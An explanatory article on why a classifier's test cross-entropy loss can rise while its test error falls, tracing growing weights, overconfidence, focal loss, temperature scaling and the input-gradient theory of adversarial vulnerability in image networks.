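# Gradient overfitting: rising cross-entropy test loss, falling test error and adversarial vulnerability

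## Test error, cross-entropy loss and adversarial examples

Gradient overfitting is a pattern that can appear late in the training of a neural network that sorts inputs, usually images, into classes. The network makes fewer and fewer mistakes on images it wasn't trained on, but its cross-entropy loss on those same images rises. This loss is a score based on the probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and a rise normally means that the network is getting worse. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) suggested the name in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, after seeing that such a network also became easier to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to the image. Why the loss rises, and whether the rise is related to this vulnerability, both depend on what each quantity measures.

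### Logits, probabilities and two kinds of loss

A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers, one score per class, called logits. The network's decision is the class with the largest logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

$$q_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

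Here $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for the input $x$, and $q_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to that class.

The 0/1 loss is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, and its average over held-out examples is the test error. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log q_c(x)$, where $q_c(x)$ is the model's probability for the correct class $c$ and the logarithm is natural. Many papers call this loss the negative log-likelihood. Below, "test loss" means cross-entropy averaged over held-out examples.

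Two hypothetical networks show how much these measures can differ. Both classify the same image as cat, dog or horse, and Network B's logits are five times Network A's.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | 2, 1, 0 | 10, 5, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 |
| Decision | cat | cat |
| Cross-entropy if the image shows a cat | 0.41 | 0.007 |
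| Cross-entropy if the image shows a dog | 1.41 | 5.01 |

The decisions are identical, so the 0/1 loss is too. B's cross-entropy is about sixty times smaller than A's if the image shows a cat, but more than three times larger if it shows a dog.

Now suppose that A and B classify ten images of this sort, and A gets three wrong while B gets two wrong. The error is 30% for A and 20% for B, but the average cross-entropy is 0.71 for A and 1.01 for B. B is more accurate but has the higher loss, nearly all of which comes from its two confident mistakes.

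The margin makes the same point more generally. It is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so it is negative when the network misclassifies the example. In the table, the margins on a cat are 1 for A and 5 for B, and on a dog they are −1 and −5. Dividing through by $e^{f_c}$ gives the cross-entropy in terms of differences between logits:

$$-\log q_c(x) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq c} e^{f_k(x) - f_c(x)}\Big)$$

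When the margin is large and positive, every term in the sum is tiny and the loss is close to zero. When the margin is large and negative, the loss is roughly the margin's absolute value, so it can grow without limit. The error depends only on the margin's sign.

### Why training uses cross-entropy

People who use a classifier mostly care how often it is wrong, but gradient descent can't minimize that error rate directly. It works out how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With the 0/1 loss, which counts wrong decisions, a slight change in a weight leaves nearly every decision as it was. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the loss jumps at the few points where a decision flips. *Theory of Deep Learning III*, a 2018 paper, describes the classification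 error as ["invisible to the optimizer"](#) in this setting.

Training therefore minimizes a smoother surrogate loss, and *Theory of Deep Learning III* stresses that gradient descent acts only on this surrogate. Cross-entropy is a suitable surrogate because it responds to every small change in the weights. It also gives an upper bound on the error. When the model misclassifies an example, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least log 2, about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means that the error is at most about 10%.

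Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, prove a finer version that compares a network with the best its class of functions can do. In the simplest case, where that class contains the best possible predictor, the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore allows an excess error of up to 20 percentage points. At an excess loss of 0.5, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the error.

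These caps guarantee a low error when the loss is low, but the error can also be low when the loss is high. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) acknowledges that, without a matching lower bound, nobody can prove that the network with the better cross-entropy also has the lower error.

Test loss can rise without test error rising because minimizing cross-entropy is a stricter requirement than maximizing accuracy. Expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the network's probabilities match the true ones, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. To maximize accuracy, the network only has to rank the most probable class first, as *EXACT* (2022) points out. Suppose 60% of a set of blurry images show cats, 30% dogs and 10% horses. A network that assigns exactly these probabilities to each image has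 an expected loss of 0.90, while one that assigns 98%, 1% and 1% has an expected loss of 1.85. Both answer "cat" every time and are wrong 40% of the time.

### Held-out data, overfitting and early stopping

Researchers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets. Gradient descent uses the training set to adjust the weights. Researchers use the validation set to make choices about training, such as how long it should last, and keep the test set for the final measurement. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, and training typically takes many epochs.

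A network overfits, in the ordinary sense, when it keeps improving on the training set but gets worse on new data, because it has begun to fit peculiarities of its training examples. François Chollet writes in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that performance on validation data improves at first and then peaks, a pattern he calls universal. In the plain case for a classifier, the test error itself starts to rise.

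The standard remedy is early stopping, in which the researcher evaluates the network on validation data after each epoch and keeps the version with the best result. The researcher must choose whether to compare versions by loss or by error, and the two can be lowest at different epochs, as Guo and colleagues observed in 2017.

Guo and colleagues note that once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy training loss by becoming more confident in its predictions.

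### Adversarial examples and how an attack finds them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction. For an image, the modification is a perturbation δ, a small number added to each pixel value. A limit ε on its size keeps the change small, and the meaning of "size" depends on the choice of norm:

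- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With this norm, every value in the image may move by up to ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total, so a large change in one place leaves less for the others.

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set the ℓ∞ limit at 0.5% of the pixel range, which they describe as invisible to humans. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.28 pixel ranges. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.28, an attacker could instead change a single value by 28% of its range, which a viewer might well notice.

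Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way to search for a harmful perturbation. Its ℓ∞ form often starts at a random point within the limit ε. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has gone beyond ε. In one training set-up, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used seven steps, each a fifth of ε long. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes only one step.

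PGD needs access to the network's internals. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and says researchers study such attacks mainly to test a system against worst-case adversaries.

### Vulnerability, adversarial error and damage

Four quantities describe what an attack does, and they are easy to mix up.

Adversarial vulnerability is the probability, over inputs, that some perturbation within the limit changes the predicted class, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The definition covers every possible perturbation within the limit, but an experiment tries only those its attack finds, so a measured vulnerability is at best a lower bound. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried several attacks on the same networks and got considerably different values.

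Adversarial error is the error rate after an attack of fixed size. Accuracy damage is the drop in accuracy the attack causes, so adversarial error equals ordinary error plus accuracy damage. Loss damage is the average rise in cross-entropy the attack causes.

Accuracy damage can never exceed vulnerability. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and perturbations within the limit turn 30 of those 80 into mistakes and move 6 of the other 20 from one wrong class to another. The vulnerability is 36%, because 36 predictions changed. The accuracy damage is only 30 percentage points, because the other 6 images were already misclassified. The error rises from 20% to an adversarial error of 50%. If an attack corrected a mistake, the gap would widen, because vulnerability would rise and accuracy damage would fall. The two are equal if the classifier makes no mistakes before the attack,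 since every change of class is then a new error.

Accuracy damage can also change when ordinary test error changes, even if adversarial error does not. If test error falls from 30% to 20% while adversarial error stays at 60%, accuracy damage rises from 30 to 40 points.

An attack can cause loss damage without changing the network's decision. Suppose an attack moves Network B's logits on the misclassified dog from (10, 5, 0) to (11, 4, 0). The cross-entropy rises from 5.01 to 7.00, but the decision is "cat" both before and after the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also caution that rescaling all the weights by a constant changes the cross-entropy, and therefore the loss damage, without changing the decisions.

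### The input gradient

The term "gradient overfitting" refers to the growth of the input gradient, $\partial_x \mathcal{L}$, on held-out images. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, which PGD uses to change an image while the weights stay fixed. It is easily mistaken for the gradient that drives training, which is the derivative of the same loss with respect to the weights, with the image held fixed.

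The input gradient can be used to estimate how much a small enough perturbation can raise the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the most harmful perturbation changes each input value by ε, with the same sign as its derivative. This raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the most harmful perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

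Random noise is much less harmful because its effects mostly cancel. If all 3,072 derivatives of a CIFAR-10 image had the same size, a perturbation with random signs would typically change the loss by about 1/55 as much as the adversarial one. This first-order estimate treats the loss as linear near the image, so it can fail for larger perturbations.

Differentiating the cross-entropy shows what makes the input gradient large or small:

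$$\partial_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \neq c} q_k(x)\,\big(\partial_x f_k(x) - \partial_x f_c(x)\big)$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues print this sum with the opposite sign, which doesn't change its size. Each term multiplies the probability of a wrong class by the sensitivity of a logit difference to the pixels. For Network B on a cat image, the wrong classes' probabilities total 0.007, so the gradient is small unless the logits are extremely sensitive. On a dog image they total 0.993, so the gradient reflects nearly the full sensitivity.

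## 2017: test loss rises while test error falls

In 2017, two research groups published training runs in which a network's loss on held-out images rose while its error rate fell. Guo and colleagues noticed the pattern while investigating why modern networks are overconfident. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) used one such run to illustrate a theorem that suggests why the loss rises.

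### A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, a deep network with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. They used stochastic depth, which skips some layers at random during training. Their dataset, CIFAR-100, has 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375.

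Test error and test loss both dropped immediately at epoch 250. The network then overfitted, with test loss rising until the end of training while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues rescaled the loss curve to fit on the same plot as the error, so the plot shows when the loss rose but not by how much. They report seeing this trend in only some of their overconfident networks.

In Guo and colleagues' interpretation, the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Very large networks trained with little regularization still did well on new data, which seemed at the time to contradict learning theory. Guo and colleagues suggested that such networks do overfit, but that the overfitting appears in their probabilities rather than their error rate.

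They had other evidence that overconfidence was a recent problem. A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its predicted class. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Making a ResNet deeper or wider could lower its error but increased the gap between confidence and accuracy.

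Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, narrowed the gap, and kept narrowing it as Guo and colleagues increased the penalty well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. They say they can't claim that any of these factors causes overconfidence, but the weight decay result fits an explanation based on the size of the weights.

### Four thousand epochs on CIFAR-10

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. They used stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of examples, and kept the learning rate constant. They added no weight decay or other regularization. These are the values they report for six epochs:

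| Epoch | Validation loss | Validation error | Training loss | Training error | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 12.4% | 0.1 | 4% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 10.4% | 0.03 | 1.2% | 16.5 |
| 200 | 0.77 | 11.1% | 0.02 | 0.6% | 19.6 |
| 400 | 0.77 | 9.1% | 0.002 | 0.07% | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.01 | 8.92% | 0.0001 | 0% | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 1.18 | 8.9% | 0.00003 | 0% | 27.54 |

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, here for the last layer. It doubled between epochs 50 and 4,000. Validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. (A caption in the same paper puts the final error at 8.3%.)

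The error temporarily rose from 10.4% at epoch 100 to 11.1% at epoch 200, and most of the overall improvement came before epoch 400. Over the last 3,600 epochs, the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which would be 20 images in a set of 10,000, while the loss rose by 0.41. This run is therefore good evidence that the loss can rise a lot without the error rising, but weaker evidence that very long training makes a network noticeably more accurate.

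Test loss can rise while test error falls even without a cut in the learning rate. In Guo and colleagues' run the loss began to rise after such a cut, but Soudry and colleagues saw both trends with a constant learning rate.

### Why the weights keep growing

The theorem concerns a much simpler model, a linear classifier with two classes. It has a weight vector *w*, and it decides between the classes by the sign of the product $w^\top x$, where *x* is the input. To simplify the notation, Soudry and colleagues reverse the sign of *x* for every example in the negative class. A positive product then always means a correct decision, and $w^\top x$ is the margin. The cross-entropy for one example is

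$$\ell(w^\top x) = \log\big(1 + e^{-w^\top x}\big)$$

which is the general formula for cross-entropy in terms of logit differences, with only one wrong class.

The training data are linearly separable if some *w* classifies every example correctly. On such data, no finite *w* minimises the cross-entropy, because doubling a *w* that classifies every example correctly doubles every margin and so lowers every example's loss. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small enough steps brings the training loss towards zero while the length of *w* grows without limit.

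The growth is slow, and a case with only one training example, which they work out in an appendix, makes the reason clear. Let the example be *x* = (1, 0). Replace the loss with $e^{-w^\top x}$, which is almost the same when the margin is large, and make the steps so small that training is continuous. The second weight then never changes, and the first follows

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = e^{-w_1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_1(t) = \log\big(t + e^{w_1(0)}\big)$$

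The gradient that increases the weight gets weaker as the weight grows. Starting from zero, the weight is about 4.6 at time 100 and about 9.2 at time 10,000, so doubling the weight requires squaring the time. The training loss is $1/(t+1)$, which falls much faster than the weight grows.

With many training examples, the direction of *w* changes too. Each update adds a mixture of the training examples to *w*, and an example's share in the mixture is roughly $e^{-\text{margin}}$. If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, the first example's share is about 150 times larger. If *w* doubles in length, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, have much influence on the direction.

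That direction is the one of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. Soudry and colleagues write it as the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top x_n \ge 1 \ \text{for every training example } x_n$$

Their main theorem combines the growth and the direction. After *t* steps of gradient descent,

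$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all separable datasets. In the exceptional cases it grows at most like log log *t*, so $\hat{w}\log t$ still dominates for large *t*.

The training loss falls like 1/*t*, but for almost all datasets the gap between the direction of *w* and that of ŵ shrinks only like 1/log *t*. Training from 1,000 steps to about a million makes the loss a thousand times smaller but only halves the gap. The decision boundary can therefore still be moving when the training error is zero and the training loss looks negligible.

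### The effect on held-out examples

Now take a held-out example *x*, again with its sign reversed if it belongs to the negative class. Its margin after *t* steps is

$$w(t)^\top x = (\hat{w}^\top x)\,\log t + \rho(t)^\top x$$

If ŵ classifies the example correctly, the margin grows and the loss goes to zero. If ŵ misclassifies it, the margin becomes increasingly negative, and the loss grows in proportion to log *t*. For example, if $\hat{w}^\top x$ is −0.5 and the remainder is negligible, the loss is about 3.5 after 1,000 steps and 6.9 after a million. If $\hat{w}^\top x$ is +0.5, the loss falls from about 0.03 to 0.001 over the same interval.

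Soudry and colleagues prove in Corollary 6 that if ŵ misclassifies even one validation example, the total validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as a constant times log *t*. No example's loss can be negative, so the total is at least the loss on that one example, and gains on correctly classified examples can't cancel its unlimited growth. The corollary doesn't give the epoch at which the rise begins.

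The growing length of *w* explains the rising loss but not the falling error, because multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by a positive number leaves every decision unchanged. The error can fall only because the direction of *w* is also changing. Suppose that the margins of 100 held-out examples all have a size of 0.5 log *t*, positive for correct decisions and negative for mistakes. After 1,000 steps, the classifier gets 12 examples wrong and the average loss is 0.45. By a million steps, the change in direction has corrected three of the mistakes, but the average loss has risen to 0.62 because the loss on each of the other nine has about doubled.

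The theorem implies the rise in loss but not the fall in error. Soudry and colleagues expect error to fall "for many datasets" because a boundary farther from the training examples tends to classify new examples better. The proof doesn't rule out the changing direction moving a held-out example to the wrong side of the boundary.

### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The theorem holds for any starting point, but it has several conditions:

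- The classifier is linear and the training data are linearly separable.
- The loss falls smoothly towards zero as the margin grows, and its slope shrinks exponentially. The two-class cross-entropy meets this condition.
- Training uses plain gradient descent with a fixed and sufficiently small learning rate, and it continues indefinitely with no penalty on the weights.

Soudry and colleagues prove a version for cross-entropy with any number of classes, which holds for almost all separable datasets. In small simulations, the weights approached the same direction under stochastic gradient descent and under gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. They did not under Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. The choice of method therefore affects where the boundary ends up, but any method that brings a linear classifier's cross-entropy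 towards zero must make its weights arbitrarily large.

Part of the argument also holds exactly for deep networks. If a deep network classifies every training image correctly, doubling the weights and biases of its last layer doubles every logit and lowers the training loss. Without weight decay, the training loss therefore has no minimum at finite weights here either.

The logarithmic growth and the maximum-margin direction carry over exactly to neural networks only in special cases. In one, the last hidden layer stops changing and its outputs are linearly separable, so the last layer is a linear classifier on fixed inputs. In another, only one layer of a two-class network is trained, the loss goes to zero, and the ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, eventually stop switching on and off. All the layers change together in an ordinary training run, so the theorem applies to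 the CIFAR-10 network only by analogy.

The numbers in the table fit the analogy loosely. If the weight norm grew exactly like log *t*, it would increase by the same amount each time the epoch count doubled. It actually increased by 2.9 from epoch 50 to 100, 3.1 from 100 to 200, 0.7 from 200 to 400 and 1.6 from 2,000 to 4,000. The training loss fell by a factor of about 3,300 between epochs 50 and 4,000, whereas a loss proportional to 1/*t* would have fallen by a factor of only 80.

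The theorem also doesn't cover the early part of the rise, because it assumes training data that the classifier can separate. At epoch 200, the network still got 0.6% of its training images wrong, but the validation loss had already risen from 0.52 to 0.77, more than a third of the total rise. The same mechanism may have been at work by then, since a network can lower its training loss by becoming more confident about the images it gets right, even while it gets others wrong.

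### Which examples carry the loss

If the explanation is right, a shrinking group of misclassified images should account for the rising loss. The CIFAR-10 table allows a rough check. At epoch 50, the average validation loss was 0.52 and the network misclassified 12.4% of the images, so the average loss on those misclassified images was at most 0.52/0.124, or about 4.2. By epoch 4,000, the average loss had risen to 1.18 and the error rate had fallen to 8.9%, which raises the upper limit to about 13.3. A loss of 4.2 corresponds to a probability of about one in 66 for the correct class, and a loss of 13.3 to about one in 600,000.

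These are upper limits, because correctly classified images also contribute to the loss, and their contribution can be large. With ten classes, a network can classify an image correctly while giving the correct class a probability just above one tenth, which produces a loss of almost 2.3. The averages in the table therefore can't show which images were responsible.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten after epoch 150 and again after epoch 250. At each epoch they measured the average loss over all test images, and separately over those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. The overall average rose markedly after epoch 150. The average for correctly classified images kept falling, so only the misclassified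 images pushed the overall loss up.

Images move between these groups during training, which could distort the comparison. As a network corrects its easier mistakes, the harder ones remain, so the average loss of the misclassified group rises even if no image's loss has changed. But moving an image between groups doesn't change the average over the whole test set. That average rose too, so the loss on some images must have increased.

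The probabilities changed as one would expect if the logits were growing. Mukhoti and colleagues tracked their entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. It fell throughout training for both correct and incorrect test predictions, so the network's confidence in its wrong predictions rose too. The network reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300, but by epoch 350 even more training images were in the highest confidence band.

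### Changing the loss to test the explanation

So far, this evidence shows several things happening at the same time: weights grow, confidence rises and test loss goes up. Mukhoti and colleagues also changed one of the suspected causes. They trained otherwise similar networks with focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the example becomes easier:

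$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p$$

Here *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and γ is a number the researcher chooses. With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 3, the gradient on the last layer's weights is about 0.4% as large as under cross-entropy when *p* is 0.9, and about 1.3 times as large when *p* is 0.1. Training with focal loss therefore does much less to make confident, correct predictions more confident.

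If that incentive causes the rise, test loss should rise much less under focal loss, and it did. The loss on misclassified test images climbed steeply after epoch 150 with cross-entropy, but much less with focal loss. The table below gives the final results for the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. All losses are ordinary cross-entropy, and the last column divides test loss by test error to give the same upper limit as before.

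| Training loss | Test error | Test loss | Highest possible average loss per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.95% | 0.41 | 8.3 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 4.93% | 0.23 | 4.6 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 4.98% | 0.19 | 3.7 |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 5.25% | 0.18 | 3.5 |

Focal loss with γ = 1 or γ = 2 gave almost the same error as cross-entropy, but about half the test loss. The difference on the misclassified images is probably larger than the last column shows, because the networks trained with focal loss had a higher loss on the images they got right.

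The weight norms also fit the explanation. At first, the last layer's weight norm was larger in the networks trained with focal loss than in the one trained with cross-entropy. Between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network's test loss rose, its norm became the largest. Mukhoti and colleagues measured only the last layer because batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network) and weight decay make the norms of earlier layers hard to interpret. Changing the loss function alters the whole course of training, so this experiment doesn't prove that the size of the weights alone makes the difference.

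They therefore also tested a linear classifier with two weights, without batch normalization or weight decay. The data were four clusters of points in a plane, with 10% of the labels deliberately flipped. Cross-entropy and focal loss with γ = 1 produced the same decision regions, but cross-entropy produced much larger weights. The cross-entropy classifier assigned more than 90% confidence to nearly all its mistakes, while confidence was much lower for the focal-loss classifier's mistakes.

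This isolates the effect of weight size better than the deep networks do, because the decisions were the same. Soudry and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, however. With so many flipped labels, a straight line almost certainly can't separate the training data, so the weights settle at a finite size instead of growing forever.

### Whether the network is getting worse

Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rise in validation loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse", because the weights are merely getting larger and the model may be improving. They advise against using the validation loss or a plateau in the training loss to decide when to stop training. They recommend using the validation error instead, since it may keep falling while the validation loss rises.

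Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern and called it overfitting. The two papers agree about the error rate but judge the network by different uses. If a user needs only the predicted class, a network that makes fewer mistakes is better, however confident those mistakes are. Guo and colleagues were concerned with systems that also use the probabilities, such as a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about whether there is an obstacle ahead. If the network is wrong with high confidence, nothing prompts the car to rely more on those sensors. For this purpose the network has become worse, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

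Mukhoti and colleagues cut the test loss of the cross-entropy ResNet from 0.41 to 0.20 by dividing all its logits by 2.5 after training. This correction, known as temperature scaling, doesn't change which class the network predicts, so the result supports the view that much of the excess loss comes from the scale of the logits.

Stopping training earlier is a less satisfactory solution. Mukhoti and colleagues took the cross-entropy network from the epoch at which its confidence on validation images best matched its accuracy. Compared with the network at the end of training, its confidence on test images also matched its accuracy better, but its test error was significantly higher.

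## 2018–2019: the experiment that named gradient overfitting

Guo and colleagues and Soudry and colleagues saw test loss rise while test error fell, but neither group reported attacking its networks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues did, while studying why networks that take larger images are easier to fool. Their 2018 paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks Increases with Input Dimension*, argued that standard networks have larger input gradients when their images have more pixels, and that these gradients make them vulnerable. The term "gradient-overfitting" comes from a figure caption in an appendix to the revised version, which they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019.

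### From the input gradient to the damage an attack does

Write *g* for the input gradient at an image *x*. If a perturbation δ is small, the loss changes by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx g\cdot\delta = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker wants the largest possible sum with a perturbation of size at most ε. Suppose the attacker measures size with the ℓp norm, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about such sums, then sets a ceiling:

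$$g\cdot\delta \;\le\; \|\delta\|_p\,\|g\|_q \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For *p* greater than 1, the attacker reaches the ceiling by choosing

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}$$

For *p* = 1, the best attack puts the whole change on the value with the largest derivative. This gives Lemma 2 of the paper, which states that an ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\partial_x\mathcal{L}\|_q$ to first order.

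If an input has two values, with derivatives 3 and −4, and ε is 0.01, an ℓ∞ attack changes the values by 0.01 and −0.01, which raises the loss by 0.07. An ℓ2 attack changes them by 0.006 and −0.008 and raises the loss by 0.05. An ℓ1 attack changes only the second value, by −0.01, and raises the loss by 0.04.

Averaging the lemma over images gives the loss damage but not the vulnerability. Because the 0/1 loss has no useful derivative, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use loss damage in place of accuracy damage and test in experiments whether this works.

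In one test, they trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 with different penalties on the input gradient, then attacked each in several ways. Vulnerability increased almost linearly with the average gradient norm for every kind of attack. The first-order estimate therefore explains much of the difference in vulnerability between networks, at least among those with the same design.

### Why a gradient penalty resembles adversarial training

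Lemma 2 also connects two ways of making a network more robust. In the form of adversarial training that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analyse, each image contributes the average of its ordinary loss and its loss after an attack. Substituting the first-order estimate gives

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(x)+\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\big)\;\approx\;\mathcal{L}(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\partial_x\mathcal{L}\|_q$$

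The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The two sides are nearly equal when ε is small (Proposition 3 in the paper). Training on attacks from the fast gradient sign method, which uses the ℓ∞ norm, amounts to penalizing the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Training on ℓ2 attacks amounts to penalizing the gradient's ℓ2 norm, a method that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991 to help networks generalize.

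Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the proposition by training CIFAR-10 networks with both penalties and both kinds of attack, over a range of strengths. Each penalty and its matching form of adversarial training gave nearly the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy. Penalizing one norm also reduced the other and protected against both kinds of attack. The relation between gradient norm and vulnerability hardly depended on the training method.

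These experiments changed the gradients deliberately, so they are better evidence for the link between gradients and vulnerability than a comparison of networks whose gradients happen to differ. The protection also lowered accuracy, by about the same amount for all four methods.

They also tried the cross-Lipschitz regularizer from earlier work, which penalizes the sensitivity of the difference between every pair of logits. At high strengths it gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The loss gradient gives a logit difference more weight when the wrong class has a high probability, so penalizing the loss gradient mainly affects images that the network is unsure about or gets wrong. The cross-Lipschitz penalty treats all pairs of classes alike, including pairs of wrong classes.

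### One neuron with many inputs

The second part of the theory explains why gradients should depend on image size. Suppose a network consists of one neuron, which multiplies each of *d* inputs by a weight and adds the results. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Before training, software usually draws the weights at random with variance $1/d$, so a typical weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each of the $d$ terms in the sum then has variance $1/d$, and the output has variance 1 for any $d$. This keeps the signal at a steady strength as it passes through a network.

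An ℓ∞ attack moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the output. The total effect is

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| \;\approx\; \varepsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt d$$

Each weight gets smaller as *d* grows, but the number of weights grows faster than they shrink.

For weights from a normal distribution, the average absolute value is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$. With 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, an attack of size 0.005 moves the output by about 0.22. With the 196,608 inputs of a 256-by-256 colour image, the same change per value moves the output by about 1.77. The output has a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 1.77 can easily change its sign. A perturbation with random signs would typically move the output by only 0.005 in both cases.

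In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and co-authors had also used a linear model to argue that vulnerability grows in proportion to the input dimension *d*. They assumed that the size of the weights doesn't depend on *d*. With the usual initialization, vulnerability grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

The growth also depends on how one compares attacks on images of different sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the change per pixel value fixed, which means that the limit on the ℓp norm must increase as $\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$. If the derivatives have a typical size *s*, the gradient's ℓq norm is about $d^{1/q}s$, and the loss rises by

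$$\varepsilon_p\,\|g\|_q \approx \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}\, d^{1/q}\, s = \varepsilon_\infty\, d\, s$$

The result is the same for every *p*. Vulnerability stays constant only if *s* shrinks like 1/*d*, but initialization makes it shrink like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

They justify the rescaling on the grounds that it keeps the ratio of image strength to perturbation strength constant, which they think corresponds roughly to what people notice. With a fixed limit on the ℓ2 length instead, the first-order damage at initialization wouldn't grow with *d*.

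### The theorem for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth occurs in deep networks with ReLU units, both fully connected and convolutional. They assume that:

- Each ReLU lets its signal through half of the time, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and a path from input to output passes through each layer at most once.
- Every weight has mean 0 and variance 2/*m*, where *m* is the number of inputs to its neuron. Engineers call this He initialization.
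- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input value has the same set of path types to the output, where the type records how many inputs each neuron on the path has. Convolutional networks satisfy this almost exactly, except near the image's borders.

The proof uses the fact that the derivative of a logit with respect to one input value is a sum over all paths from that input to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU on it is active, and zero otherwise. Squaring the sum produces cross terms between different paths, which average to zero over the random weights.

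In what remains, each step along a path contributes 2/*m* from the weight and 1/2 from the ReLU, which multiply to 1/*m*. Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 500 and 100 neurons. One input value has 500 × 100 paths to a given logit, and each contributes 1/(3,072 × 500 × 100). They add up to 1/3,072, which is 1/*d*. The sizes of the hidden layers cancel, so the network's depth and width hardly matter.

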